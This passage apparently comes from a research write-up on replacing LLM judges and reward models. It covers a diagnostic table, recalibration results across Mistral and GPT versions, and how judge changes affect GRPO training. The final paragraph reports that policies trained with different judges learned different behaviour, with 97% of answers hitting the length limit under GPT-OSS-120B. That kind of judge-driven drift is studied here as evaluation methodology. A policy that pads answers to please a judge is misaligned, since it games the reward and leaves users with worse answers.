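|---|---|---|
| The scores barely distinguish between answers | More than half are identical, or sound and flawed examples differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
| The ranking changed | The versions agree less with each other than each agrees with itself when repeated | Rescore the answers or keep the old judge |
| The general level changed | More than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions differ | Recalibrate the scores |

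The newer Mistral had the first problem, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when it replaced the older version. The test correctly identified a shift towards strictness between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On a larger set, recalibration reduced the share of differing pass-or-fail decisions from 33% to 19%. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the thresholds need testing on other data.

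In GRPO training, a uniform change in the reward model's strictness matters least because it leaves the advantages unchanged. A change in how it ranks the answers changes which ones training reinforces, and giving every answer in a group the same score removes the training signal.

Replacing the judge can also change the behavior a policy learns. In *Judging the Judges*, the policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged about 3,000 characters per answer on a medical test, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 4,700. Only 16% of answers reached the length limit with Gemini, compared with 97% with GPT-OSS-120B. An auditor who only rescored old answers would miss this difference, because it appears only after training with the new judge.
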